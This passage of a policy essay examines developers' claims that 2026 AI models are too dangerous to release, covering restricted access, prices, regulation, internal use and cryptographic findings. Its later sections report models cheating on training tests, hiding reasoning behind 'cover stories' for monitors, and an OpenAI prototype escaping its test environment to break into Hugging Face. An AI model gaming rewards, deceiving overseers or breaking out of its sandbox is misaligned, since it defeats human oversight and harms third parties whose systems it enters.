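| Mythos 5.2, November | Approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic used the same two-name arrangement for version 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September. The company used it again for version 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing a halt to new general releases.

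### What a restriction can earn

If scarcity made a restricted model more valuable, its developer could charge more for it. Anthropic's prices show little sign of this after June.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | $25 | $125 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5 | $30 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | $8 | $40 |

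Anthropic charged approved customers the same for Mythos 5, the restricted version, as it charged the public for Fable 5. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as its successors. Part of the higher price may have been due to scarcity, but it could also reflect higher running costs, and partners at first used the model for free.

Restricting a model can also bring a company closer to the customers it most wants. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber included endorsements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI worked with drug companies such as Amgen and Moderna, and had three large consulting firms help customers adopt the model. This looks much like ordinary software sales to large companies. Firms that build their research around a model while it is restricted may keep paying for it afterwards.

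Some safeguards also protect the developer's revenue. Fable 5's filters screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic says it blocks distillation because the copies could reach the public without safeguards. That is a real concern, but Anthropic would want this filter to protect its revenue even if Fable 5 could not harm anyone.

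The gain critics mention most is influence over regulation. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, quotes David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping public rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The June order is poor evidence for that accusation, because it deprived Anthropic of its best products for nearly three weeks, while OpenAI's restricted preview lasted 13 days.

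Anthropic's next step fits the accusation better. It began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to help companies and governments decide when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work an attacker needs to do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, and the first is close to the idea of marginal risk that independent researchers had proposed in 2024. But the companies drafting them have an obvious interest in the standard officials will use to judge their failures.

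### What a restriction costs

The main cost of restricting a model is lost sales, and estimates of that cost are poor. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, said that Mythos Preview would probably push Anthropic's yearly revenue "into the hundreds of billions". *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he did not explain the figure. It suggests that Anthropic might have been building interest in a model that was not ready as its initial public offering approached. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published sales figures for its restricted models, so outsiders cannot calculate what the restrictions cost.

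Anthropic waited 63 days between announcing Mythos Preview and selling Fable 5. It replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after 69, so the wait was nearly as long as one of these models lasts as the company's best product. About two weeks into the wait, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was fairly close to Mythos Preview at hacking, and could sell it to customers Anthropic was turning away.

But Anthropic may not have had the computing capacity to serve all those customers. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge separately until it had enough capacity. If capacity was also short in April, withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic less than Wiblin supposed. A shortage would also have given the company a commercial reason to delay, although it would not explain why it restricted the model to cybersecurity.

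Safeguards cost money too. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before Fable 5's launch. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and acknowledged that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Calling a model dangerous may also lead the government to treat it as dangerous. In June Anthropic argued that Fable 5 was no riskier than models already on sale, but its launch announcement had said that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards. The announcement made it easier for officials to believe that a gap in the safeguards was an emergency.

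There are too few figures to show that the restriction on Mythos Preview made money overall. Calling a model too dangerous to release cost Anthropic much less revenue once it could sell the same model to the public under another name. A developer can now announce that a model is dangerous, give approved users the unrestricted version and still collect revenue from everyone else. Restricting its cyber models likewise cost OpenAI little, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Premise 2 is therefore stronger for these later restrictions than for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public entirely.

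### "Scare, hype, release"

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, sees the same routine of "scare, hype, release" from 2019 to 2026. He notes that some of the people behind OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic. The financial columnist Matt Levine calls such warnings "business negging", comparing them to an insult meant to attract the person insulted. Ingram quotes Levine's joke that Sam Altman of OpenAI reached a $150 billion valuation by saying nobody should let the company build its product.

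Developers say they restrict models because they are worried about them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told TIME he believes that is their reason. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that vetting let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner than it otherwise could.

Marcus is right about the sequence, but an honest developer would also warn people, hold the model back while it built safeguards, and then release it. The developer's conduct after the publicity fades is better evidence of its motives. Seven months after the first announcement, Anthropic still required organisations to apply for Mythos, and Fable 5 had launched with filters that turned away most questions about biology and chemistry. A company interested only in attention would have had little reason to keep annoying its customers. The suggestion that Mythos Preview was not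 ready also looks weak, since British government testers were already using it in April and Anthropic sold a version of the same class in June.

A claim can still be true when the company making it profits from it, but the profit is a reason to discount the company's word and look at independent evidence. For Mythos Preview, that evidence included Mozilla's repairs and the British government's tests, which are equally good evidence however much Anthropic gained from its announcement. The public had much less evidence about GPT-Rosalind, so OpenAI's motives matter more there. A coming share sale increases the reward for exaggeration, but it also increases the risk of legal penalties, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors.

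### Thresholds, tests and laws

By 2026, Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, was the US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation. He told TIME that companies do not get to decide how much they may pollute his child's drinking water, and that they should not make this decision either. Anthropic partly agrees. Although it objected to the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

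The main restrictions of 2026 did not follow from the companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 "high" for hacking ability and released it generally with safeguards. It restricted GPT-5.6, which was below the "Critical" threshold, when the government asked. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its formal review had found catastrophic risk to be low. The thresholds define when a model needs more protection before release, but a company can still withhold a model that falls below them.

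Government testing has a similar limit. Under the June executive order, companies may give federal agencies early access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before a wider release. Testers can find out whether a model is as dangerous as its developer says, but they cannot make the developer release it if they find it harmless.

The European Union has stronger powers over releases. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers apply to models on the European market, so a developer can largely avoid them by keeping a model off it.

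American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar publication from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

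California's law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Read literally, this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim that a model would help ordinary fraudsters would probably not be covered. Even for a covered claim, the state would need evidence from inside the company to prove a case.

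| Possible check | On a decision to release | On a decision to withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Yes, if the company follows them | No |
| US government testing | Yes, but formally voluntary | Can test the claim, cannot order a release |
| US export controls | Yes, though courts may limit them | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Not directly; requires disclosure | Only through the rule on false statements |
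| New York's RAISE Act | Not directly; requires disclosure | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not directly; requires disclosure and audits | No |

The gap in the last column has a good reason. Wrongly releasing a model harms other people, while wrongly withholding it also loses the developer sales. Lawmakers could still require a developer that publicly cites danger as its reason for withholding a model to let an independent body test it and publish a verdict. This would check the claim without forcing a release.

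### Who gets left out

Vetting favours people whose credentials the developer can easily recognise. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside American institutions. GPT-Rosalind was closed to researchers outside the United States for nearly five months. The June order excluded foreigners by nationality, whatever their work. Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing that month reached more than 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries, but criminals can attack hospitals and banks in any country.

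OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by verifying individuals automatically and promising clear criteria instead of case-by-case decisions. This helps independent researchers who have the right documents, but is less useful to those who have promised their clients confidentiality, because OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its most permissive models for customers who do not let it see how they use them.

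Restricting access to a model also makes it harder to check claims that it is dangerous. Anthropic invited security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, so outsiders could test its safeguards. But they needed Mythos 5 to learn how dangerous the model was without those safeguards, and Anthropic chose who got access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes asked applicants to show that they would use the models for security or biomedical work, so a researcher who wants to check whether a restriction is justified may not qualify.

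## Models and findings kept inside the company

Researchers who could not get into Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes could at least ask approved users what the models did. When a developer keeps a model for its own staff, outside researchers have no such users to ask. Keeping a model internal does prevent some harms, since a fraudster cannot clone voices with a model he cannot use. But a model that breaks into other people's computers during a test does the same damage whether or not the public can buy it. The phrase "too dangerous to release" implies that keeping a model internal is the safe choice because the danger starts with release, which is true only of the first kind of harm.

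Part of a danger claim is that withholding the model would prevent or delay the harm. That is plausible for misuse by outsiders, as long as nobody steals the weights. It fails for *misalignment*, where the model itself pursues something its developer does not want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models as well as public ones. It considers misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain situations, and rates catastrophic harm from it as unlikely in outside use "compared with internal usage". A developer's own network holds the weights, the training code and the monitoring software, so a misbehaving model could do more damage there than in a customer's chat window.

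### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on November 24, 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. They also said the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests.

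The report gives two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

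Staff were debating whether to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use. Some people inside and outside the companies asked whether to train new ones at all. Only halting training would address the problems the sources described, because a model that can deceive the people who monitor it could still deceive them if it were kept inside the company. Companies that kept their strongest models internal could still earn some revenue by selling products for business, science and mathematics.

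An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company's responsibility started in training and covered its own use of models.

Readers could not check much of this because Axios did not name its sources or the models, and "many employees" could mean 30 people or 3,000. The sources got no publicity, and keeping models internal would cost their employers sales, so premise 2 of the precedent argument gives less reason to doubt them than to doubt a company's press release. But employees often own shares, which may rise if investors hear that the company has astonishing models in reserve. Anthropic's shares had started trading five days earlier.

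### The attack on Hugging Face

Public evidence already showed that an unreleased model could do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a research prototype on a set of security problems called ExploitGym. The model tried to cheat. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident*, it apparently expected to find the answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had meant to keep the model off the internet, but the model broke out of the test environment and then into Hugging Face's systems, using a previously unknown software flaw and many thousands of actions. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have learned only several days later that its model was responsible.

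GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that month, also took part, though OpenAI had not explained how. But in an update reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype. It had in effect already decided against release, and that did not prevent the attack. The company also found that the models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

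The conditions of the test limit what the incident shows about finished products. The test called for hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing it. Buck Shlegeris, who had persuaded Connor Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2, suspected that some of the models had also had no alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer wants. OpenAI had not said whether they had. If he was right, the same behaviour in a released model may pose little risk to customers, and the greater risk is to the staff and neighbours of AI laboratories, where unfinished models run without safeguards.

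Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, thought OpenAI deserved credit for testing models that rarely refuse requests, since refusals hide how dangerous a model could be. A developer that wants evidence that its model is dangerous therefore has to take some risk to get it.

Outsiders could confirm this harm because the victim reported it before OpenAI did, but they knew much less about the cause. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. In a late August report, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Inquirer, 2026). Astral Codex Ten suggested that OpenAI might have come forward only because law enforcement was already investigating, and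 asked how many similar incidents nobody had heard about. If a model damages only its developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it.

### Amodei's announcement of 30 November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and some news reports conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay in releasing a model, but the delay was to *pretraining*, the first large stage of training, for a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train.

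The pause on general release had no end date. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for signs of harmful use. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Customers kept access to the models already on sale.

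| What Anthropic delayed | Until when | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers are good enough | Whether a new model appears |
| Pretraining of the next model | January 2027 at the earliest | Almost nothing |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated; limited during further tests | Almost nothing |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Almost nothing |

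Outsiders could see that Anthropic was not releasing a model, but not whether it had one ready to sell or whether the classifiers were the reason. Anthropic also set the standard for the classifiers and would decide when they met it. A measurable standard is possible, as an earlier Anthropic goal shows. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, compared its results with those of outsiders who had attacked the company's biological-weapons classifiers for rewards between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. If Anthropic published a pass mark for the new classifiers before testing them, and let outsiders run part of the test, people could tell whether it had met its condition or had just decided to resume sales.

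The 14-day wait, like the limit on full internal use, restricts what Anthropic does with its own models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would wait two weeks after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step against full *recursive self-improvement*, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He proposed that lawmakers start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

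In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of each measure. In its model, the pretraining pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research would continue, though the group thought this estimate slightly too low. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. All these figures are very uncertain.

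Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since six weeks may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over competitors but hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous model.

Readers also asked whether the pause was real. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose the pause if it were only a cover. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the training schedule and is willing to risk their job.

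Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have been rewarding restraint, which would support premise 2, or reacting to weekend rumours, also reported by Nolan, of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Nobody can separate the two from one morning's trading. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and started to move more than 100 others, a sacrifice that the share price does not measure.

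### Proofs from models nobody else can use

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Axios cited both as signs of what the unreleased models could do. Outsiders could verify the results themselves, because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, anyone can download the file and have a computer check every step.

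The computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that such proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that experts often have to check it. For example, a theorem might be about every number with a certain property, but a slip in the definition could mean that no number has it. The computer would still accept the proof, but the proof would be worthless. This is a small worry for a famous problem, because many people know what the statement should be.

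So premise 1 fails for this kind of ability. A developer can show that an unreleased model is very good at mathematics by publishing a proof it wrote, without giving anyone access to the model. The proof does not show how often the model failed first or how much a person helped. It is also no evidence that the model is dangerous, so an honest developer and a dishonest one could publish the same proof and claim that the model is too dangerous to release.

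### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

Mathematical ability is most directly dangerous in cryptography, which protects messages and payments with calculations that would take an attacker too long to be practical. Anyone who finds a much quicker method can read the messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two such discoveries that the company's researchers made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

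Neither the HAWK result nor the AES result affected any system in use, so Anthropic published the details in July. Green explained that outsiders could easily check the HAWK result, because the attack took a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a theoretical speed-up, which was harder to verify.

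On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about more serious findings. Each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They reported them to the US government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new *post-quantum* standards, encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

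The companies did not name any affected algorithm, so independent cryptographers could not check how dangerous the flaws were or whether the reassurance was justified. On 2 December, government agencies announced that American companies had disclosed such discoveries to them. The announcement is better evidence than a developer's word alone, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not choose or pay the agencies. But the agencies gave no technical details either. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A statement by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions can be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate,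 but outsiders could not tell how serious this one was.

They could check a little by watching what the companies did. Both said they were bringing forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The move costs money, so a company that had invented the weaknesses would have little reason to bring it forward. Outsiders will be able to confirm part of the move, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption it uses.

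The companies could also have offered stronger evidence. In April Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes of its reports on unpatched software flaws, so that people could later confirm what it had known. The joint statement contains no hash. Outside cryptographers could also choose some keys and ask the companies to break them, which would prove the ability without revealing the method. This test would work only if the attack were fast enough to run, perhaps on shortened keys, and it would tell attackers which system to study. If the whole internet still depends on that system, this risk may be reason enough not to run the test.

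Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, defended this kind of secrecy within limits. She wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to understand it and make repairs. But she distinguished caution about publishing from slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so a pause would leave weaknesses undetected. It also wouldn't be safe to assume that a few laboratories or one country would keep such discoveries to themselves.

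The joint statement cites her in support of continuing the research. She has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the two companies have an interest in continuing. She credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent review. She wants the laboratories to work with cryptographic researchers as well as security agencies, but the joint statement mentions consulting only the government.

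### When the developer keeps using the model

A developer can withhold a model from everyone else and keep using it without hypocrisy if the danger is that criminals would misuse it, because trusted staff can use it safely. But if the danger is that nobody can control the model, the developer's own use needs the same justification as a release.

Internal use also changes the incentives in premise 2. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $2 million in publicity by calling a harmless model dangerous but lost $5 million in sales. Suppose the company also gains $4 million from being the only one able to use the model, because rivals cannot build on it or train their own models on its answers. The company now gains $1 million overall from the false claim. Premise 3 matters less, because a developer that wants to keep a model to itself doesn't have to say anything, and the public may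 never learn that it exists.

If the danger is real, inspection could answer this version of the precedent argument, but publishing the model would not. In October Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access", and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said it could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Inspectors could say which of these reasons applied to each omission, which OpenAI had not done in its GPT-4 report. They could also check things that people without access cannot, such as whether pretraining stopped and whether researchers waited the full 14 days.

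Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. They would also need the right to publish an unwelcome verdict, and a company that admits them voluntarily may be able to send them away. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the law to require companies to admit evaluators, along with "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. His proposals would cover internal use, unlike the laws that apply only when a company puts a model on the market. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step through a defined process. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents.

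Lifland supports these proposals, although he expects disputes over what to block because the science of measuring risk is immature. He still thinks government judgement would be better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

A developer can also support its claim that a model is too dangerous to release by giving up its own use of the model. OpenAI said it barred its researchers from using the Hugging Face prototype. An inspector could confirm this from the access records without publishing anything that would help an attacker.
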